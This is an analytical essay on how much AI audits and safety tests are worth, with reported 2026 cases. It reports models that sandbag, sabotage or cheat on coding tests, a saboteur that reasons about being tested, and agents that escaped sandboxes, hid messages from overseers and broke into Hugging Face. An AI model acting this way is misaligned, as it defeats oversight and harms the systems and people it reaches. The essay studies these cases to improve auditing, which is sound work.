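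Nobody can tell whether the method would have any value to the developer without knowing its false-alarm rate. At a 5% chance of danger, a test has value only if it flags dangerous systems more than 1.9 times as often as safe ones. A method that catches 58% of dangerous systems would need a false-alarm rate below about 31%, and one that catches 35.5% would need a rate below 19%.

The experiments with harmless models give false-alarm rates, but from very few models. Treutlein and colleagues' perfect score, with three out of three saboteurs caught and two out of two harmless models cleared, is weak evidence about the underlying rates. A method that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that flagged 78% of harmless models would clear both about 5% of the time. A method with rates this bad would be worth nothing to the developer. Taylor and colleagues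 say they cannot estimate detection rates from so few models and a single team of auditors.

Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues say their models may be easier to audit than one whose faults developed more diffusely, because training on one narrow behaviour leaves traces inside a model. Taylor and colleagues think their sandbagging models may be harder to catch than one that learned to underperform by accident, because theirs were trained specifically to deceive auditors. Results also depend heavily on the training method. Averaged over all the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

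Every rate above comes from models that conceal a flaw out of trained habit, if they conceal it at all. None covers the case that worries people most, a model that works out when it is being audited and behaves well then. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) note in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that no existing test model reliably evades audits this way.

Prasanna and colleagues at Redwood Research propose auditing such a model indirectly, by training a second, weaker model on the first model's answers to ordinary questions and then questioning the second model about its goals. They tried this on 14 of Sheshadri and colleagues' models. Under the most direct questioning, the original models admitted to their planted behaviour in 22% of answers on average, and the second models in 65%. The increase was much smaller when the second model started from a different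 base model or when the original had been trained more strongly against confessing.

They also checked for false alarms by copying a model with no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the copy claimed to have the behaviour in at most 1.5% of answers. For the other two, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment, the rate reached 16.5%, compared with 97% and 100% for copies of models that had them. A copy is therefore about six times as likely to report one of these two behaviours if the original model has it as if it does not. This ratio is the same as the strong test's, but further answers from the same model would add less evidence because they are not independent.

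Even an accurate audit of a model does not cover the whole product. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds their recent messages about late nights, and a separate service classifies this as a crisis. The chatbot responds as if to an emergency, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. A test of the language model alone would miss this, so it is less sensitive to danger in the product than to danger in the model.

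### What interpretability added

In the hidden-objective game, Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to its agent's success. In one run, the agent noticed signs inside the model of a tendency to recommend bottled water too often, then confirmed it by questioning the model.

However, the older interpretability tools worked by helping the agent trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it, and for a real flaw there may be no such data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a newer tool in the same game without access to the training data. One copy of the model turns the model's internal activity into a written explanation, and another copy reconstructs the activity from that explanation. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. Auditors found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts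 with the tool and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

This is a large improvement, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. The explanations can also be wrong, and sometimes describe text the model never saw. Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them with other methods, which probably reduces false alarms.

The three best tools for testing Sheshadri and colleagues' models were all behavioural. Interpretability tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, made little difference on a second group, and lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the two groups with the strongest training against confessing. The most successful behavioural tool had a second language model write the beginnings of many documents, which the target model continued with no sign that it was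 in a conversation. The model often revealed things this way that it would not reveal when answering a user.

For example, models with one of the planted behaviours give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. No interpretability tool helped the agent find this. A behavioural tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

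The tools often failed because the agent used them badly. One interpretability tool showed activity related to the format of programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general coding questions and never looked for cheating. Another tool pushed models towards honesty, and they admitted to faults they did not have. The agent succeeded 22.3% of the time with that tool, compared with 35.5% with no extra tool. A more skilled agent might get more from the same tools, so the low figures may partly reflect the agent.

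Taylor and colleagues' auditors had an interpretability tool that looked for signs of deception inside the models. It would have improved their guesses somewhat, but they didn't trust it enough to rely on it, and double negatives set off false alarms. Their most useful method was to train a model on a single correct answer and see if its scores jumped. This restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this method before they evaluate a model, since it can remove sandbagging even if they don't know which models are doing it.

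*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that the gains from interpretability tools on planted behaviours may not carry over to naturally occurring ones. If they do not, experiments on planted behaviours may rank the tools in the wrong order for real audits.

### Systems that recognise a test

An audit is useful only if the model behaves as it would in normal use. Anthropic used its newer interpretability tool to look for signs that a model had recognised a test without mentioning it. The signs appeared 16% of the time in a test of whether its models take destructive actions while coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. They appeared less than 1% of the time in real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

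Another of Anthropic's tests gives a model the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In some runs, the model declined without mentioning a test, but the tool's explanation described the situation as a "constructed scenario". Those refusals are weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does, so the 16% is not an error rate, but it can be used to illustrate how much value a test might lose. If a dangerous system recognises the strong test 16% of the time and always passes when it recognises it, the sensitivity falls from 60% to about 50%, and the test is worth 15.7 units to the developer instead of 20.5. If dangerous systems recognised the test more than 68% of the time, it would be worth nothing. Current models could be well below that figure and a future model above it,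 particularly if the most dangerous systems are also the best at spotting tests.

One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs shows what this might look like. In a simulated exercise, someone pressed it to deploy another model without permission. In its written reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage, considered that it might be in a test, and noted that refusing might earn it more freedom later. It then checked whether the person's claimed authority existed, found that it didn't, and correctly refused. An auditor who saw only the final answer would have counted this as good behaviour, but the researchers caught the saboteur because they could read its reasoning.

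### One model, three measurements

A test's result sometimes depends on how the testers score it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

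METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. R&D World gives the results under three ways of scoring:

| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| As failure, which is its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

The uncertainty range for the middle figure runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR said it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

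Suppose a company required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of more than a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under the other two scoring methods but not under the usual one, which gives it a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Testing it on more tasks of the same kind would not settle this, because the disagreement is over what a cheating attempt shows about ability. Counting cheating as failure could make the model look weaker than it is, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as success could make the model look stronger than it is, because a loophole may be much easier to find than a solution.

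The evaluation still showed that the model cheats a lot. That may be more useful than the time horizon for deciding how much to trust the model with unsupervised work.

### What a clean record can show

Most tests of a well-behaved model find nothing. If a system fails with probability q on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−nq) when q is small. This chance falls to 5% when nq is about 3. So after n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

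3 / n.

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. An audit of 2,100 independent conversations with no failures would therefore put the rate below about 1 in 700. If people then had ten million conversations a day with the system, about 14,000 of them could go wrong each day without contradicting the audit. To show with the same confidence that failures happen less than once in ten million conversations, the developer would need about 30 million independent conversations without a failure.

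The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Treutlein and colleagues' auditing agent started its 2,100 conversations from only about 700 different instructions, so an audit like theirs would give less assurance than 2,100 independent trials. And if a system recognises that it is being tested, even a large number of trials without a failure puts no limit on how often it fails in real use.

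For the developer with a 5% chance of danger, what matters is how often a dangerous system would fail during testing. Suppose that safe systems never fail, so any failure is conclusive, and that the developer runs 2,100 independent trials:

| How often a dangerous system fails | Chance that the audit catches it | Chance of danger after a clean audit | Value of the audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
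| Once in 1,000 trials | 88% | 0.6% | 43.9 |
| Once in 10,000 trials | 19% | 4.1% | 9.5 |
| Once in 100,000 trials | 2% | 4.9% | 1.0 |

A system that fails once in 100,000 conversations would fail about 100 times a day at ten million conversations a day. If one bad failure is enough to cause the harm, this system may be just as harmful as those that fail more often, yet a clean audit provides almost no evidence against a failure rate this low.

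Auditors can do better by looking for situations that make failure more likely. If they found scenarios in which the rarest failure occurred once in 1,000 trials instead of once in 100,000, the same audit would be worth 43.9 units instead of 1. Treutlein and colleagues' agent found sabotage by models that flagrantly sabotaged fewer than 1% of coding requests from outside users. Interpretability might also help by showing what a model would do in situations nobody has thought to test. Developers will need that kind of evidence, or safeguards that work even if the system is dangerous, for catastrophes that happen once in billions of uses or only when a system has the chance to take control.

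### Relying on a test that is worse than it looks

A developer who uses a success rate from an auditing game as the sensitivity of a test could easily be wrong by a wide margin. For example, the earlier developer holds back a system with a 15% chance of danger unless it passes the strong test. That test might catch only 20% of dangerous systems instead of the 60% the developer assumes, even if the developer is right that its false-alarm rate is 10%.

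The developer expects to gain

0.85 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.15 × 0.4 × 1000 = 76.5 − 60 = 16.5.

The true figure is

0.85 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.15 × 0.8 × 1000 = 76.5 − 120 = −43.5.

The developer thinks a pass has lowered the chance of danger to 7.3%, but it is really 13.6%, still above the 9.1% threshold. The test leaves the developer 43.5 units worse off and raises the public's risk of a dangerous release from zero to 12%.

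The same mistake does little harm to a developer who starts with a 5% estimate that the system is dangerous. They would have released it anyway, and the test stops a few dangerous releases. Acting on the test result is worth 0.5 units instead of the 20.5 they expected, so they lose only what they overpaid for the test. Overrating a test therefore does the most harm when a developer releases a system because it passed.

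The developer may be unsure of the test's sensitivity. If it is either 60% or 20%, a pass justifies release at the 15% starting chance only if the developer is more than 72.5% sure of the higher figure. At 70% sure, relying on the test would lose 1.5 units on average, so the developer should hold the system back whatever the test finds. But suppose an auditing game could settle which figure was right. There would be a 70% chance that it confirmed the higher figure, in which case the developer would use the test and gain 16.5 units. Otherwise, the developer would hold the system back. The game would therefore be worth 11.55 units, which is a good reason to pay for experiments with planted flaws.

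### Why a little information can be worth nothing

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that the first small amount of information can have no marginal value. Their result covers signals whose quality ranges continuously from useless to informative. If the probability of each signal and the decision-maker's best choice both change smoothly as quality rises from the no-information level, the value of information rises from zero with a slope of zero. Buying a little information is then worse than buying none if even a slight improvement in quality costs something.

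This happens because a weak signal changes the choice only slightly, and the original choice was already the best available, so a slight change gains almost nothing. Suppose a developer has to decide how much to spend on safeguards, the right amount is uncertain, and the loss grows with the square of the error. In the standard case of normally distributed uncertainty, a signal whose correlation with the right amount is 0.1 captures 1% of the value of perfect information. With a correlation of 0.5 it captures 25%, and with 0.9 it captures 81%. (If each unit of effort bought one more independent observation, the value would rise from the start, so the result depends on how research turns effort into quality.)

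A release decision is all or nothing, so sensitivity can improve over a longer range without adding any value. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, a test with a sensitivity of 10% is useless because it flags dangerous and safe systems equally often. At a 5% chance of danger, the test has no value until its sensitivity passes 19%, and each percentage point after that is worth half a unit. At a 15% chance, it has no value until its sensitivity passes 49%, and each point after that is worth 1.5 units. Only a developer at the 9.1% threshold benefits as soon as sensitivity rises above 10%.

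Early interpretability research may be on this flat part. A funder who judged each project by whether it would change a release decision now could reject them all, even if together they would produce a valuable test. Suppose one project would raise a tool's sensitivity from 10% to 19%, a second would then raise it to 40%, and each costs 3 units. At a 5% chance of danger, the first is worth nothing by itself, but the two together are worth 10.5 units and cost 6.

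This order also lets the funder stop after the first project. Suppose there is an even chance that the second project can succeed, and the first will show whether it can. Committing to both at the start would lose 0.75 units on average, while funding the first and continuing only if the result is good would gain 0.75. So early research can be worth funding even when its first results don't change any release decision, as long as it shows whether further research is worthwhile and the funder is willing to stop if it isn't.

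The flat start disappears when findings are rare but conclusive. At a 5% chance of danger, a tool that caught only 2% of dangerous systems and never flagged a safe one would be worth 1 unit, because it would occasionally stop a dangerous release. Interpretability researchers who want their work to be useful early should therefore concentrate on findings that other people can check, even if their tools miss most flaws. The tool that catches 2% would be worth nothing to the developer who faces a 15% chance of danger and is already holding back. A pass would give that developer reason to release only if the test caught more than 43% of dangerous systems, again with no false alarms.

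## Have results changed decisions?

A developer who ignores a test gets nothing from it, however accurate the test is. So the value of a test also depends on responsiveness, the probability that the decision-maker acts on a result when the result calls for a different choice. In the running example, where the chance of danger is 5% and nobody can halt the system after release, the strong test is worth

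20.5 × responsiveness,

so a developer who heeds half of the fails gets 10.25 units from it. If the test costs 15 units, it is worth running only if responsiveness is above 73%.

Acting on failing results more often can help as much as improving the test. For a developer who acts on half of them, raising the test's sensitivity from 60% to 80% adds 5 units, while acting on three quarters of them with the same test adds 5.1.

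For a test result to stop a release, somebody has to notice it, understand it and pass it to people who can stop the release, and those people have to do so. If each of these four steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, responsiveness is 41% and the test is worth 8.4 units.

The formula also assumes that the developer heeds false alarms as often as real warnings. Otherwise, the test is worth 30 times the share of real warnings heeded, minus 9.5 times the share of false alarms heeded. A developer who investigates every fail, then acts on 80% of the real warnings and 20% of the false alarms, gets 22.1 units. That is more than the 20.5 from obeying every fail, because the investigation works as a second test. But real dangers are often harder to fix than false alarms, so people may be more tempted to explain them away. A developer who acted on every false alarm but only 30%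 of the real warnings would lose 0.5 units.

### Promising a response in advance

A company can try to make its decisions more responsive to results by announcing in advance what it will do. In an if-then commitment, the company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks.

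The promise matters because the developer may still gain by releasing a system after a bad result. The developer in the earlier example, who bears only 300 of the 1000 units of harm, would expect to gain 4 units by releasing a system that had failed the strong test. If it has publicly promised to hold back after a fail, and breaking the promise would lose it 10 units of trust, it will hold back, and the test is worth 20.5 units to society. Keeping the promise loses the developer only half a unit on average, because fails happen 12.5% of the time and the developer gives up 4 units each time.

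Such a promise is too weak if breaking it brings a large reward. In Tan's race, where deploying first is worth 75 units more than letting a rival do it, a 10-unit loss of trust would not stop a developer from breaking the promise. A promise to obey the weak test would also do harm, because the developer does better by ignoring that test.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which Anthropic said the system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Williams and Freund trace the policy's escape clause from a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency"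 in 2023 to a broader one in the second version, under which Anthropic might relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

The policy changed at least one decision. By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its models carried little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Although it had no strong evidence that the risk was high, it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks in this area without something like the policy. He is less sure that it was worth the effort. More than nine months later, despite a large randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so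 nobody knows if the safeguards prevented anything.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which drops the pledge to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). The company keeps its existing safeguards and will publish a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, along with a Risk Report every three to six months.

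Anthropic explains that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but the results don't establish that they are dangerous. By the time longer studies finish, more powerful models are available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results persuaded few people, and Washington was more interested in competitiveness. Anthropic also thought that the safeguards needed at the highest levels might be more than any single company could provide.

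Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also questions the quality of the information. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he thought that meeting the requirements could mean pausing for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

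In the running example, suppose the pledge makes a developer hold back after every reported fail, but such pressure also leads its testers to report only half of the fails. The test is then worth 10.25 units, the same as for a developer who reports every fail honestly and heeds half. Outsiders are worse off under the pledge, because the company tells them that the unreported fails were passes, so a declared pass leaves a 3.7% chance of danger instead of 2.3%. Dropping a pledge therefore improves decisions if a developer without one would heed an honestly reported fail more often than testers under one would report a fail. People disagree about Anthropic's change largely because they guess differently about these two probabilities.

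Critics doubt that the pledge was ever more than a statement of intent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one argued that a company that can change its promise at any time has not committed to anything, because what really mattered was whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. Another said that people had relied on the promise, including when choosing careers. Karnofsky replied that his earlier writing on if-then commitments had discussed escape clauses and had aimed at regulation, not at companies pausing voluntarily. But that writing also promised delay "if needed", without saying that the promise depended on rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists, among the commitments Anthropic abandoned, one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

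Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have been a more credible sign of danger than a report that calls the risk too high and then justifies the release anyway. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the new reports. Even so, they came to view the change more favourably, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought it better for the company to admit this than to break its promise, or to invoke the escape clause, which would give it a reason to play down the extra risk.

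Anthropic's record suggests that a company will keep a promise when doing so is not too burdensome, as with the 2025 safeguards. It dropped the more burdensome promise before it had to decide whether to keep it, as one would expect if the penalty for breaking a promise is mostly embarrassment. Karnofsky himself does not believe that such a policy would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly and unilaterally. Less than six months after he wrote this, OpenAI paused some of its training.

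### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In May 2026, agents running on an experimental OpenAI model began to get around the limits of their sandboxes (isolated test environments). They left messages for each other on an internal server and reached the internet through it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw some of this in late May. The leaders who handled a security incident on the same server on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. Their staff closed the routes they knew about and restarted the company's cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July, the agents had found new routes, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

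OpenAI's security alerts caught the activity on 19 July. The company later found that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running them on these evaluations. Better tests alone would not have fixed these problems, because people who had seen earlier signs had also not told the right colleagues, and the company had decided to resume testing in July without understanding what those signs meant.

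Once OpenAI understood the situation, it immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Over the following weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

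Meanwhile, on 7 August, OpenAI decided that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Fortune's *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath* (2026) confirms that Astra had no part in the attack. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. Since the responses to the attack and to the Astra finding overlapped, an outsider can't tell how much OpenAI would have paused for either one alone.

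Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading company slowing down a model because of cyber concerns. But OpenAI said at the time that it would eventually release Astra. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it restarted the largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, 27 days after the finding. The finding changed the timing of the release and the precautions around it, so OpenAI acted more like the earlier developer who repairs a system that fails a test than the one who holds it back.

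OpenAI also adopted a new rule that if its monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This small-scale if-then commitment puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It may hold up better than a promise to pause a whole company, because stopping one run for an afternoon loses very little. The monitoring is a larger burden, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

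### The pause in September

OpenAI paused training again within weeks. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) instead links the pause to 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet. The dates favour TechSpot's account. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began around 20 September, several days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on government websites.

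According to TechSpot's headline, a kill switch also failed during the escape. In the earlier calculations, the chance to halt a system was worth 25 units, assuming a halt always works. If a halt worked only half the time, that chance would be worth half as much, and the difference could matter most when a halt is needed.

OpenAI learned more about its security during the pause by having teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, and staff fixed these before training resumed. This was a better test than the one in July, when the company closed the known routes and the agents soon found others. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, also describes moving training and evaluation to offline environments.

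OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a standard it set itself and judged itself to have met. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

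### A shelved release and a halt to testing

The case closest to the running example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October. In late September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal) reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. But the news broke eight days after the September escape, while OpenAI's training was still on hold, so the company had other reasons to be cautious. It is also unclear whether OpenAI has cancelled the model or only postponed it until it behaves better, which would be very different responses to the test results.

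*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. If OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look, it improved another company's decisions, a benefit that would be left out if the value of information were calculated for a single developer.

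The breaches at both companies happened during tests, which violates the condition in Good's theorem that running a test does no harm. Halting the tests was reasonable, but it also cut off information about what the models could do. A developer who stops testing for several weeks but keeps training ends up with a more capable model that it knows less about. The halt is therefore most useful if the developer uses it to make testing safe and also pauses the related training, as Anthropic did in part.

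### A safety case with no known decision

Sometimes outsiders cannot find any decision that a result affected. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

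*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review that took a team of six about four person-months. The reviewers found the safety case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model. But they could not tell from the safety case, the company's safety framework or the published description of the model whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as exploratory research.

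If the argument came after the decision, or none of the decision-makers read it, it had no value for that decision, though it might still improve later ones. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they began and commented on a draft near the end. Their uncertainty shows that the public documents don't settle whether the argument informed the decision. It isn't evidence that the company ignored its own analysis.

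The reviewers also wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it. The argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and Google DeepMind is working to improve some of them, since a model that understands its situation is a more useful product. If the safety case doesn't specify what would invalidate it, it gives nobody a reason to stop when the model improves. Stating the conditions would turn it into something like an if-then commitment.

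### How much the cases show about warnings and races

| Case | What the company learned | What it held back | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It could no longer argue that weapons risks were low | Use of the models without stricter safeguards | Safeguards still in place in 2026 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Some training and use of tools | Two weeks for most deployment-focused training |
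| OpenAI, August 2026 | Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | Many Astra workloads | Release began after 27 days |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Its models had breached real systems | External cyber evaluations and some training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | A model had escaped its environment | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its limits in tests | A public release | Not known |

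In three of these cases, the company acted only after its models had broken out or broken into something. The other three began with tests or assessments, and in two of those the company went ahead with extra precautions. The companies do respond to bad news, but nobody outside them knows what they would have done without it. A company whose agents had taken over part of its research systems would have had to shut some of those systems down for repairs even if it didn't care about the danger to others.

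Tan's model of two sides racing to deploy, in which both would suffer any catastrophe, predicts that a limited disaster will not slow the race by itself. OpenAI did slow down after the Hugging Face attack, which it called a "warning shot", but the pauses lasted days or weeks. Eleven days is about 2% of the 18 months that Gan allows for the full-speed race, so a company could pause that long without losing much of its lead. Much of the loss also fell on OpenAI, whose agents had misbehaved. It had to repair its systems, warn federal agencies and inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Tan's remedy is a penalty that falls on one side only, so a company that slows down after its own embarrassing accident does not contradict the model.

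A better test would be a company that stopped for months because of a danger everyone shared, while its rivals continued. No case here clearly fits, though GPT-6.1 Astra could if OpenAI keeps it off the market for long. There are some signs of a wider response. Condon reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown and that the United States and China have agreed to share information about AI dangers. But President Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes". If rivals respond to each other's restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, these announcements could matter more than the pauses, but so far nobody has slowed down much.

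The known cases are also a poor guide to how often companies act on warnings, because companies choose most of what they disclose. Suppose, for illustration, that companies receive 100 warnings and act on 20. If the public hears about 15 of those 20 and only 4 of the 80 that companies ignored, companies will appear to act on 79% of warnings instead of 20%. The known cases can also understate how often companies act, because a company that quietly fixes a problem after an early warning has no incident to report, while one that misses the warning may end up in the news, as OpenAI did.

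Companies could make their responsiveness measurable by logging every result that crosses a threshold they set in advance, recording what they did about it, and letting outside assessors read the log. Even a log of 20 results would help. If a company had acted on 10 of them, and the cases were independent, its responsiveness would probably lie between 27% and 73%. That would be just enough to conclude that the strong test, at a cost of 15 units, was not worth running at that company until it changed how it responds.
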